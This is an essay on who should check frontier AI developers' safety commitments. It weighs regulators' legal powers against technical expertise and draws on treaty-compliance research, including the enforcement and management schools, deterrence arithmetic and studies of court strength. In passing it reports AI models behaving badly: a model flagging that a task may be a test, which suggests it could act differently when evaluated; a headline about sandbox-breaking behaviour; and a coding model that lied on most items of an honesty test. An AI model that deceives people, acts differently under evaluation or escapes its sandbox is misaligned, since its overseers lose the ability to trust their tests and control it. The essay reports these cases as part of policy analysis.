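# Who should verify AI developers' safety commitments: enforcement powers, courts and technical expertise

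## What it takes to verify an AI safety commitment

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. In recent years they have publicly promised to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, hold back or restrict models that prove too dangerous, protect trained models from theft, and report what they find. Some of these safety commitments are voluntary, and some now have legal force. Verification means finding out whether a company kept its commitments, which requires evidence from a source the company does not control. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, and holds that companies' reports about themselves do not replace outside oversight.

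People disagree about who should check AI developers' safety commitments. Some trust regulators who can demand documents and impose fines, backed by courts. Others think that technical experts are scarce and that verification needs them, because many of the commitments concern matters that a lawyer or civil servant cannot judge.

### One promise, five steps

One common type of safety commitment is a promise to test a model for help with biological weapons before releasing it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a version of this promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits it to evaluate its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish the findings. In September 2026 it released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *System Card*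 (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, a level the company calls CB-1. The company judged that the model did not reach the CB-2 level because it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. An outsider would need to complete five steps to verify that Anthropic had kept its promise.

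An outside verifier first needs information that the company holds: the model itself (preferably including the version without safeguards), the test materials, the raw results and some record of how the company reached its decision. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) points out that even before training, a developer knows the planned training dates, the computing power it expects to use, what is in the dataset and what abilities it expects to see. Writing this down for a government would take little effort compared with the training itself. Belfield observes that these four things should be consistent with one another, so a reader with technical knowledge can spot figures that do not add up.

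Verifiers with technical knowledge still need access to developers' systems, however. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to pre-release testing by what is now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models but has no regulatory powers. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to provide access, according to a Politico story cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute could do little except ask again. Voluntary access has worked better since. UK AISI was one of three outside bodies that tested Anthropic's newest model before its release in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But a company that grants access voluntarily can also narrow or withdraw it.

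The next step is measurement, which depends almost entirely on skill. For the November model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had people work through demanding research scenarios with the model's help and then had graders assess the results. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier Claude model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. It takes biologists and machine-learning engineers to design such an exercise, find qualified graders and judge whether the testers got the best out of the model, though anyone can read the results. The model may also behave differently when a task looks like a test, and Help Net Security reports that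 the new model's outputs raised the possibility of a test more often than those of any other recent Claude model.

Somebody then has to judge the measurements against a standard. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi, who quotes the figures above from Anthropic's report, agreed with the company that the model fell short of CB-2, but complained that it was unclear what higher number would have met the threshold. Anthropic wrote that the CB-2 decision for Mythos 5, an earlier 2026 model, was "a much less clear judgment" than before, and in September it held the same conclusion "with some uncertainty". Experts have to weigh evidence like this, but their expertise does not entitle them to decide how much risk everybody else should bear. Someone also needs the authority to settle disputes over the wording of a promise.

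When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, there was no independent body to settle what the company's own safety framework required. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a group that campaigns on AI companies' conduct, describes the case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. OpenAI rated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. On a plain reading of the framework, that rating called for safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously for long periods. Two outside commentators thought the wording was clear.

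Reporting, the fourth step, takes less technical skill and more legal protection. A verifier must be free to publish unwelcome findings but must withhold details that would help a weapon builder or a competitor. Contracts with the company are a weak source of that protection. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) read twelve developers' safety policies for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found none that committed the company to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

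Finally, the finding must have consequences. Sometimes the company imposes them itself. Anthropic launched Fable 5, the predecessor of the September model, with almost all biology queries blocked, and lost legitimate users as well as dangerous ones as a result. By contrast, in August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, as Gallagher recounts, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test. xAI said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. More expertise would have added little, since the test result existed and the limit was a plain number, but no one had the power to reject xAI's explanation and stop the release.

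Legal authority therefore matters most at the start and end of the process, for getting information out of a company and for giving the verifier's findings consequences, though it also protects the report in between. Technical skill matters most in the middle. A good verifier would have plenty of both, but money and political effort are limited. A government that spends its effort on inspection powers may have little left for the salaries needed to keep engineers from leaving for the companies they inspect. Skilled staff without powers can test only what companies choose to show them, while an agency with powers but no skilled staff can obtain the system card and the raw results but has to rely on the company to interpret them. Which should come first probably depends on the commitment being verified.

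### What developers have promised

The broadest voluntary promise dates from 21 May 2024, when the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that others had joined by February 2025, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the full text. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They were to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how they would keep risks below them and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model if they could not. They also promised public transparency, except where it would increase risk or reveal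 commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. In those cases they were to share more with their home governments "as appropriate".

A note at the end of the text says it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. The signatories did not name anyone to make that assessment. They promised only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking their adherence.

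The companies' own frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's Frontier Safety Framework, turn general undertakings like these into rules, often of the form "if a model can do this, we will add that safeguard". Some are older than the Seoul summit. OpenAI had adopted its framework the year before, as one of its executives pointed out in the UK government's announcement. A company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. One version of Google's set a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version, as Stelling and colleagues document, dropped the number and refers to substantial acceleration "from historical rates", which leaves outsiders much less able to tell when a model has reached the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if it could not meet its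 own safety thresholds, though it published its reasons at length.

Statutory duties rely on the same documents. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that the meaning of "violation" remains unclear. Under the EU's AI Act, developers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which obliges them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets listed criteria. Such laws bind a company to whatever it wrote. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for it. Gallagher judges this framework to be much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, whose more detailed promises stayed outside the law.

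Whether a promise is binding doesn't determine whether anyone can check it. The table lists promises from the easiest to check to the hardest. In it, "red-teaming" means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. A model's "weights" are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model.

| Kind of promise | Example | What a verifier would need |
|---|---|---|
| Publish something by a date | A safety framework before the summit in France | A calendar |
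| Carry out an activity | Outside red-teaming before a major release | Proof that it took place, and the skill to tell a serious effort from a token one |
| Keep a safeguard in place | Access to model weights only for staff who need it | Confidential access to company systems, and security specialists |
| Act when a measurement crosses a line | No release of a model that lies more than half the time on a test | The result, a ruling on which models the promise covers, and power to stop a release |
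| Keep risk acceptable | Severe risks held below a company's thresholds | An agreed standard, and ways of estimating risk that are still immature |

The UN Scientific Advisory Board reaches a similar conclusion about what can be verified. It thinks outsiders could verify, now or soon, how much computing power a developer uses and roughly where, where the training data came from, and whether the developer followed its declared testing protocol. Outsiders cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings with current techniques.

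Developers may still break a commitment that is easy to check. When Stelling and colleagues counted, six signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published the framework they had promised. Anyone could discover this online, but that made no visible difference.

### Who could check

An AI developer can check itself through an internal audit team or a board committee. It has the best access but the least reason to look hard for problems. It can also hire an outside auditor, but it chooses and pays that auditor. A government can license private bodies, often called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to assess whether developers manage risk adequately, or it can run a testing institute with its own scientists, such as UK AISI. A regulator can demand information and impose penalties within the limits of a statute. A court can decide what a disputed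 duty means and whether the regulator exceeded its powers, but only after someone brings a case.

Verifiers of the same kind can do very different work. The version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed provided for a third-party review about once a year, limited to whether the company had followed its procedures. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had run its biological tests and signed the required forms without assessing whether the tests were any good. A four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels, proposed in January 2026, would grade how much confidence an audit can give. Employees can also give any of these verifiers evidence, if the law protects those who speak up.

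### How the promises fared when nobody had power to check

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included red-teaming, sharing information about risks, securing model weights and public reporting. (The White House Accord of September 2026 is a later set of voluntary commitments.) Nobody had the job of monitoring whether the companies carried out the 2023 commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check this from outside. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, searched what each of the 16 companies had published up to the end of 2024, and gave a company a point for each indicator its documents showed it had met.

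The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government. The average slightly overstates the companies' performance, because several received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images even though they make no models that produce either.

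The companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 of them at zero. (A table in the same paper implies an average of 23 percent, because it gives Palantir full marks where the text gives it none.) The zeros show that the public cannot tell whether these companies protect their weights, not that the weights are unguarded. Some of the companies hardly develop models, and security teams have good reasons not to describe their defences publicly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that for each of the three security indicators at least one company disclosed enough to earn the point. More public disclosure can help only so much with this commitment, which also needs a verifier to whom companies can safely give access.

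Two of the study's researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on 76 percent of them. On a yes-or-no question, chance alone would produce agreement about half the time. Both read carefully and had access to the same public sources, and they disagreed in large part because the commitments were so vague. For example, it is unclear what would count as having "protected children". An enforcement agency or a team of engineers would have had the same difficulty with the same wording. The study also cannot show what the threat of a penalty would have achieved, since none of the 16 companies faced one for breaking these promises.

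Stelling and colleagues, who did their work at the non-profit SaferAI and first published it in December 2025, asked how much the companies' own frameworks commit them to. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational, and AI companies have had a few years to develop what airlines built up over decades, so a low mark is no great scandal in itself. More telling is that a company which copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Much of the gap comes down to phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", attached to exactly the decisions, such as pausing development, that an outsider would most want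 to hold a company to. (SaferAI had helped to write one of the twelve frameworks, that of the Emirati company G42, which came third. The paper discloses this.)

Both studies measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. A company may have tight security without disclosing it, or publish a good policy and not follow it. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Stelling and colleagues concede that their method would underrate the first kind of company and overrate the second, and that outsiders can't tell them apart without independent auditing.

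## Do treaties work through sanctions or through assistance?

Most international treaties have no police force to enforce them, so they are a natural comparison for AI commitments that nobody can enforce. Governments still sign hundreds of treaties and appear to keep most of them, and scholars have argued about why since the early 1990s. Members of the enforcement school think that parties break agreements when they benefit from doing so, and that a treaty that demands anything difficult therefore needs sanctions. Members of the management school attribute most breaches to unclear rules and a lack of means, and they expect clarification, reporting and help to achieve more than punishment.

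AI developers seem to commit both kinds of breach. xAI released a model that exceeded the company's published limit for lying, and an enforcement scholar would ask what consequences the company faced. OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what its safety framework required. A management scholar would ask why nobody had clarified the wording beforehand.

### Breaking a promise without meaning to

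Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, set out the management school's position. They concede that nobody can prove that states generally keep their treaties, because nobody knows how to calculate a compliance rate. Iraq, for example, respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait. The opposite view, that states keep treaties only when it suits them, can't be proved either. Chayes and Chayes therefore treat both views as working assumptions and ask which is more useful to people who want to improve compliance. They choose to assume that states tend to comply.

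Chayes and Chayes give several reasons why it is plausible that states generally comply with treaties. Governments have too little staff time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every treaty, so officials follow the rule by default, and anyone who wants to break it has to persuade the others. The treaty probably suits the state reasonably well, since the state helped to write it. Officials also feel that treaties bind them. Chayes and Chayes illustrate this with the treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. Without the treaty, a new Soviet defence system would have led the Americans to build one too, or to make some other military move. Building the same system in breach of the treaty would have damaged every part of the relationship between the two countries for a long time.

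Chayes and Chayes accept that governments sometimes cheat deliberately, but they think other causes are more common. Negotiators often choose vague words because they would fail to reach agreement on precise ones, and two governments can later read the same clause differently in good faith. Some governments lack the money, scientists or administrators to carry out what they signed. A pollution treaty binds a state, but private firms own the factories that have to change, and a poor country may have no inspectors to send to them. Regulatory treaties also require economic and social changes that take years, so checks made in the meantime will find many states behind schedule.

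Each cause has its own remedy. If a treaty's rules are vague, the treaty can give some body the power to interpret them. The governing board of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) used such a power to decide whether the fund could attach economic conditions to its loans. Technical and financial help addresses a lack of means, and realistic timetables address delay. Regular reporting helps with all of these because it reveals problems early. Chayes and Chayes developed these remedies into a strategy in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They argued that most states had come to depend so heavily on belonging to international bodies that having to explain a lapse to the other members was itself serious pressure.

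They have little faith in sanctions, which are expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. Sanctions may also crowd out the parties' own efforts to keep a bargain going. Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, points to some evidence that outside coercion can do this, drawn from studies of individual contracts.

The management school also tolerates some noncompliance. Chayes and Chayes think a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance, which depends on the interests it protects. That is reasonable for fishing quotas, because the stock can survive some overfishing. The acceptable level would be much higher for a promise to keep a dangerous model's weights from thieves, since a single theft would defeat the promise's purpose.

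### Why harder promises need more behind them

High compliance can also mean that a treaty requires too little. Chayes and Chayes mention the International Whaling Convention, whose members kept fully to their quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) built the enforcement school's reply around this problem in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts that reduced rehearsals have harmed her district's orchestras. She counts wrong notes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds about the same number, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals switched to easier pieces.

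Governments choose which treaties to make, so Downs and colleagues look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty gives states little reason to cheat, so it survives without sanctions, and its clean record is little evidence of how a deep treaty would fare. Chayes and Chayes accept part of this argument. They write that governments may refuse strict rules if they doubt that everyone will comply, and that the result may be a looser agreement, but they think such an agreement could lead to more serious efforts. Downs and colleagues doubt that those efforts will get far without better enforcement.

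Simple arithmetic shows why depth matters. Suppose that a party can gain an amount g once by cheating, and that the others then punish it for n periods, costing it L in each. The party cares somewhat less about losses that lie further off, so it multiplies next period's loss by a discount factor δ (a number between 0 and 1), the loss after that by δ², and so on. It does best to comply if

g ≤ L(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

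Suppose a cheat loses L = 2 in each period of punishment and the discount factor δ is 0.9. One period of punishment is then a discounted loss of 1.8, which is enough to deter cheating that gains 1. If the parties agree to a more demanding treaty, under which cheating gains 5, three periods are too few because the loss is only 4.88. Four periods raise it to 6.19, which is enough. Even endless punishment is a loss of only 18, because distant losses are discounted so heavily, so it can't sustain a treaty under which cheating gains 20.

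So far the example assumes that inspectors catch every breach. If they catch only half, the expected penalty for cheating falls by half.

| Length of punishment | Largest gain deterred if inspectors catch every breach | Largest gain deterred if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 1.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 periods | 3.42 | 1.71 |
| 4 periods | 6.19 | 3.10 |
| 8 periods | 10.25 | 5.13 |
| Unlimited | 18.00 | 9.00 |

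Deterring a gain of 5 now takes eight periods of punishment instead of four. If inspectors catch only one breach in four, even endless punishment deters gains only up to 4.5, so the treaty fails. In this model, the ability to detect a breach is multiplied by the power to punish it, so neither has any effect without the other. A government with heavy penalties but poor detection would do better to hire inspectors than to raise the penalties.

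Deterrence also depends on how patient a government is. If δ is 0.5, as it might be for a government that expects to lose the next election, even punishment that never ends deters a gain of no more than 2.

Downs and colleagues ran a fuller version of this calculation for two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty, using a δ of 0.95, equivalent to an interest rate of about 5 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs a threat of two periods of punishment. The deepest cut that even permanent punishment can support is 37.19 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts get deeper. These figures depend on the assumptions used, but in general the punishment has to outweigh what the cheat gained. That gain may be much more or much less than the harm to everyone else, so a penalty that looks fair can still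 be too small.

### What happened to some real treaties

Strongly enforced treaties are too rare to compare directly with weakly enforced ones, so Downs and colleagues looked at whether deep treaties without enforcement exist. In arms control they found few. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at roughly the numbers the two sides already had or were building. The second would have let their total nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. Later treaties cut much deeper, and one reduced warheads by about 40 percent, also without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues partly discount these because the Soviet political system was collapsing, so nobody knows what Moscow would have done without a treaty. They may be right, but one could explain away almost any deep treaty without sanctions by saying that the parties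 no longer wanted what they gave up.

Trade agreements fit their argument better. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and the members authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed on deeper cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization (WTO), where a country that wins a dispute gets permission to retaliate unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the deeper cuts without the stronger procedure. The procedure still depended on the support of powerful members. In 2019 the WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, and since then a country that loses a dispute has often been able to stall the case by appealing.

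Downs and colleagues also dispute the idea that breaches are usually accidents. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty allowed the great powers to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American conversions weighed closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. Unclear treaty wording does not explain these oversized ships. Downs and colleagues also cite the battleship *Yamato*, but this is a poor example because Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty. In fisheries, the rich countries that broke many of the rules could have afforded to monitor their own fleets, but they saw little point in restraining their fishermen while other countries let theirs keep fishing.

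Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal limit. Enforcing the limit required catching a ship in the act, far from land. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water instead, so that ships would no longer have to mix it with oil. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet compliance became almost perfect. The management school credits the new rule, because inspectors in any port can see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that ports also gained the power to detain ships, which cost the owner some $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine.

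The two changes happened at the same time, so the case can't show how much each one contributed. But it does show that regulators can sometimes make violations easier to detect by rewriting the commitment. Governments could do the same for AI by replacing a general commitment to keep risk low with a list of required safeguards.

Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more to promote cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. But policymakers know little about how to produce such changes on demand, and somewhat more about how to set a penalty.

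Governments often choose weak penalties because leaders want other countries to keep their promises but expect pressure from some domestic industry to break their own. They therefore favour penalties that stop constant cheating but allow an occasional lapse. An alternative is to admit only countries that will rarely need to cheat, so that members can agree on stricter rules and enforce them. However, the states most in need of restraint may then remain outside.

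### Pooling the studies

Each school can choose case studies that support its view. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, instead collected every study they could find that measured a treaty's effects. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that the team found 224 such studies among 24,096 records. They then pooled the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically. On average, treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their negotiators intended.

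The team also looked at four features that negotiators can choose to include: enforcement mechanisms, complaint procedures, oversight and transparency. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary of the results for policymakers, reports that treaties outside trade and finance did better if they had enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies. The other three features made no detectable difference. Poirier and Hoffman advise that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

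That advice relies heavily on a small number of treaties. The pooled studies yield 199 estimates of the effects of only 53 treaties. Ten studies of the same convention give ten estimates of its effect but only one example of its design, so the number of treaties matters more here than the number of estimates. The comparison excludes the trade and finance treaties among the 53, and only some of the rest have enforcement mechanisms. If Downs and colleagues are right that strong enforcement is rare, the enforced group may contain only a handful of treaties, and one or two unusual ones could produce the result.

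The treaties also differ in ways other than enforcement. Those without sanctions include the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which had the most harmful estimated effects in the review, including an increase in child labour. The convention is unlikely to have caused that increase. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties to gain diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them. If so, the poor results partly reflect which governments signed, and a sanctions clause might simply have kept those governments from signing.

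The team tested four treaty features, including enforcement. Even if none of them had any effect, and the tests were independent, there would be almost a one in five chance that at least one appeared to matter at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The study's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, set out the comparison by enforcement in advance, so the researchers did not go looking for this result afterwards. The protocol also counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, though many people would call it transparency. The finding is a fair reason to ask for sanctions in a new treaty if negotiators can get them, but it is too weak to show how heavy they should be, or that adding them to an existing treaty would make it work.

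The finding is also weak evidence about whether good verification helps. Oversight can mean inspectors visiting nuclear plants and taking samples, or a committee reading governments' reports on themselves. The second kind is common in global health. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, a commentary on the 2025 pandemic agreement, notes that countries assess themselves each year under the existing health rules, and that critics routinely question these reports because governments can manipulate them. The outside evaluations meant to correct this are voluntary. An average across arrangements like these can hide a strong effect from the few that involve real inspection.

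Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms. This is a problem for Downs and colleagues, who use trade as their best example. They would presumably answer that a country can raise its own tariffs against one that breaks the treaty, whether or not the treaty mentions it. Few such options exist in human rights, where one government can hardly punish another by mistreating its own citizens. Some negotiators try to use trade to advance other goals. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that trade liberalisation was associated with faster ratification of amendments to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, though ratifying an amendment does not guarantee compliance with it.

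The review's results on timing favour the management school. Effects were largest when researchers measured them from signing. According to Hoffman, they were much smaller at ratification and absent at entry into force, when the treaty becomes legally binding. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that treaties work mainly through socialization, in which governments come to share expectations while they negotiate and sign, rather than through long-term legal processes. This is hard to reconcile with the finding on enforcement, because nobody can impose sanctions under a treaty that is not yet in force. Perhaps the prospect of sanctions makes governments prepare earlier. Or perhaps the governments that signed were already changing for their own reasons, in which case neither socialization nor sanctions caused the effects.

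### Who signs in the first place

That last possibility is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when those who join an agreement were already likely to comply. For example, a treaty against restricting foreign payments might be open to 100 countries, 60 of which have no need to restrict payments and 40 of which restrict them constantly. If 50 of the 60 sign and none of the 40 do, no signatory will impose restrictions, while 80 percent of non-signatories will. The treaty will appear very effective, although it has not changed any country's behaviour.

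Scholars have debated this problem using a real rule of a similar kind, Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade or run several exchange rates at once. Members can delay accepting it and keep their existing restrictions, and many did so for decades, so researchers can compare countries that had accepted it with those that had not. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that countries that had accepted the article were less likely to impose restrictions, after allowing for differences in their economies. She attributed this mainly to reputation, because a government that breaks a public legal promise loses credibility with investors and trading partners.

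Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, replied that the IMF had encouraged members to accept the article only once they had removed their restrictions and did not expect to need them again. The signatories were therefore the countries with the best prospects of complying, and some of the reasons, such as a government's private determination to keep its markets open, are not recorded in any dataset. To allow for these hidden causes, she used a statistical model that estimates the decision to sign and the later behaviour together, and most of the treaty's apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and Hopkins answered in the same year that her model relied on strong assumptions. They compared signatories with non-signatories that had looked similar beforehand, and found that much of the effect survived. But their method can match countries only on measured characteristics, so it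 does not fully answer von Stein's point about hidden causes. They also argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain its members, which seems right but leaves open how much it does of each.

Chilton and Posner (2018) argue in *Treaties and Human Rights* that researchers who found improvements after countries ratified human rights treaties may have mistaken a long-term trend for an effect of the treaties.

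When AI companies kept the promises they made in Seoul, that likewise may not show that the promises changed their behavior. OpenAI already had a safety framework when it promised to publish one, so its compliance is not evidence that the promise had any effect. Companies that had no framework and did not want to write one are a better test. Some signatories failed to publish a framework, which suggests that the promise alone had little effect on such companies.

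### Combining the two

Tallberg (2002), in *Paths to Compliance*, argued that treaties can work through both sanctions and assistance. His main case was the European Union, whose members often break its laws but seldom for long. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, first tries to prevent breaches by explaining new rules and helping to pay for what they require. If it suspects a breach, it talks to the government informally, then sends a formal letter, then a detailed legal opinion with a deadline. It can go to the EU's Court of Justice only after these steps. A government that ignores the court's judgment can face a second case and a fine, a power the member states added in the Maastricht Treaty. The court first used it in 2000, when it ordered Greece to pay €20,000 for each day it failed to deal with an illegal waste dump on Crete. Private citizens and firms can also rely on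 EU law in national courts, so the Commission doesn't have to find every breach itself.

Most EU cases end long before a fine. Tallberg attributes this to assistance and sanctions making each other more effective. Talking clears up misunderstandings with little effort, so the cases left for the court involve governments that understood the rule and broke it anyway. Those governments have a reason to settle early because they know they could be fined. Tallberg compared the EU with other international regimes and found that those combining the two approaches also did better. For example, when Russia failed to meet its obligations under the ozone regime in the 1990s, other countries offered money to help close its factories and threatened to restrict its trade.

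The EU is a favourable place to try combining assistance with sanctions. Its members gave up powers to a common court long before it could fine them, and they have a great deal to lose by leaving. Even there, someone has to decide when to stop helping and start punishing. A government that has misread a directive may submit the same incomplete report as one that is knowingly breaking it, and only staff who know the subject can tell the difference.

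## Courts and civil services in countries that sign treaties

Every member of a treaty accepts roughly the same text, yet some comply much better than others. Some political scientists point to domestic courts, because a government that expects to lose a lawsuit at home has a reason to comply even if no foreign government cares. Others point to the civil service, because ministers can't carry out a promise without competent officials. These studies are more relevant than most to the choice between legal authority and technical skill in checking AI developers. But the officials they examine work for the government that made the promise, so the studies show how capable staff help a government keep its word and give only indirect evidence of how capable inspectors would help someone else check it.

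### Why a government might sign and torture anyway

The UN Convention Against Torture took effect in 1987. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation* (Powell and Staton, 2009) reports that in an average year up to 2004, 83 percent of the countries that had ratified it without reservations had at least one reported case of state torture, and 42 percent had 50 or more. Among democracies, the figures were 77 and 30 percent. Eighty-one percent of countries broke the convention in the year they ratified it. It is hard to believe that they all intended to comply when they signed and were prevented by unforeseen events. But signing must also have some disadvantage for governments, or every country would have signed and none would have made reservations.

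Powell and Staton explain this with a game between a government and one citizen. The government's resources are worth 1 and the citizen's are worth k. If left alone, the citizen can spend k on an attack that would take a share e of the government's resources. The government can prevent this by repressing the citizen, at a cost of r. Staying out of the convention costs it p in international embarrassment. Once it has ratified, a victim of repression can sue, at a cost of d. The courts are effective with probability q, and if they are, the victim recovers a fraction b of what he lost. He will therefore sue only if

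q × b × k > d.

If k is 0.5, b is 0.8 and d is 0.1, suing is worthwhile only when the courts have more than a 25 percent chance of being effective. Below that, victims don't sue, and the government can ratify the treaty, take credit for doing so and continue to torture.

With better courts, the government has to choose between ratifying and torturing. If it ratifies and stops torturing, it loses e to the citizen's attack. If it stays out and tortures, it loses r + p, where p is the loss from embarrassment. Let e be 0.6 and r be 0.3. If p is 0.2, the government would lose 0.5 by staying out, so it stays out and tortures. If p is 0.4, it would lose 0.7, so it ratifies and stops. Good courts can therefore stop members from torturing, but they can also keep would-be torturers from joining, which is a selection effect. Powell and Staton think the United States was in this position, since it ratified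 only with reservations that limited "torture" to what its own constitution already forbade.

They tested the argument on yearly country data from 1987 to 2000, with about 1,100 to 1,600 observations depending on the measure of courts. They estimated ratification and torture together, and controlled for armed conflict, population, ties to international campaign groups and whether the country was a democracy. Controlling for democracy matters because voters who feel threatened often tolerate torture, so elections may have quite different effects from courts.

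The strength of courts was harder to measure, because a weak court can build a strong record of rulings by avoiding cases it would lose. Powell and Staton used five measures. The first was the share of a country's money that people hold in forms other than cash, on the theory that people trust banks only where courts enforce contracts. The second was an expert rating of law and order. The other three, by Cingranelli and Richards, Tate and Keith, and Howard and Carey, were coded from the US State Department's annual human rights reports. The table gives the estimated probability, in percent, that an otherwise average country has both ratified the convention and tortured.

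| Measure of courts | Any torture, weak courts | Any torture, strong courts | 50 or more cases, weak courts | 50 or more cases, strong courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money not held as cash | 88 | 76 | 63 | 44 |
| Law-and-order rating | 88 | 72 | 68 | 49 |
| Cingranelli and Richards | 66 | 60 | 29 | 21 |
| Tate and Keith | 62 | 62 | 34 | 29 |
| Howard and Carey | 53 | 57 | 24 | 22 |

On the first two measures, strong courts cut the probability of ratifying and torturing on a large scale by almost 20 percentage points. This large effect comes from comparing nearly the worst courts in the world with nearly the best (scores of 1 and 6 on a scale that ends at 6), and few governments will ever reform their courts that much. The estimate is also imprecise. For the law-and-order rating, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 44 points. Even with excellent courts, a typical country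 was more likely than not to ratify and then torture somebody.

Howard and Carey's measure shows no clear effect. It covers whether the highest court decides cases without interference, but not whether anyone obeys its decisions. A court's independence may matter little if the government can ignore its rulings.

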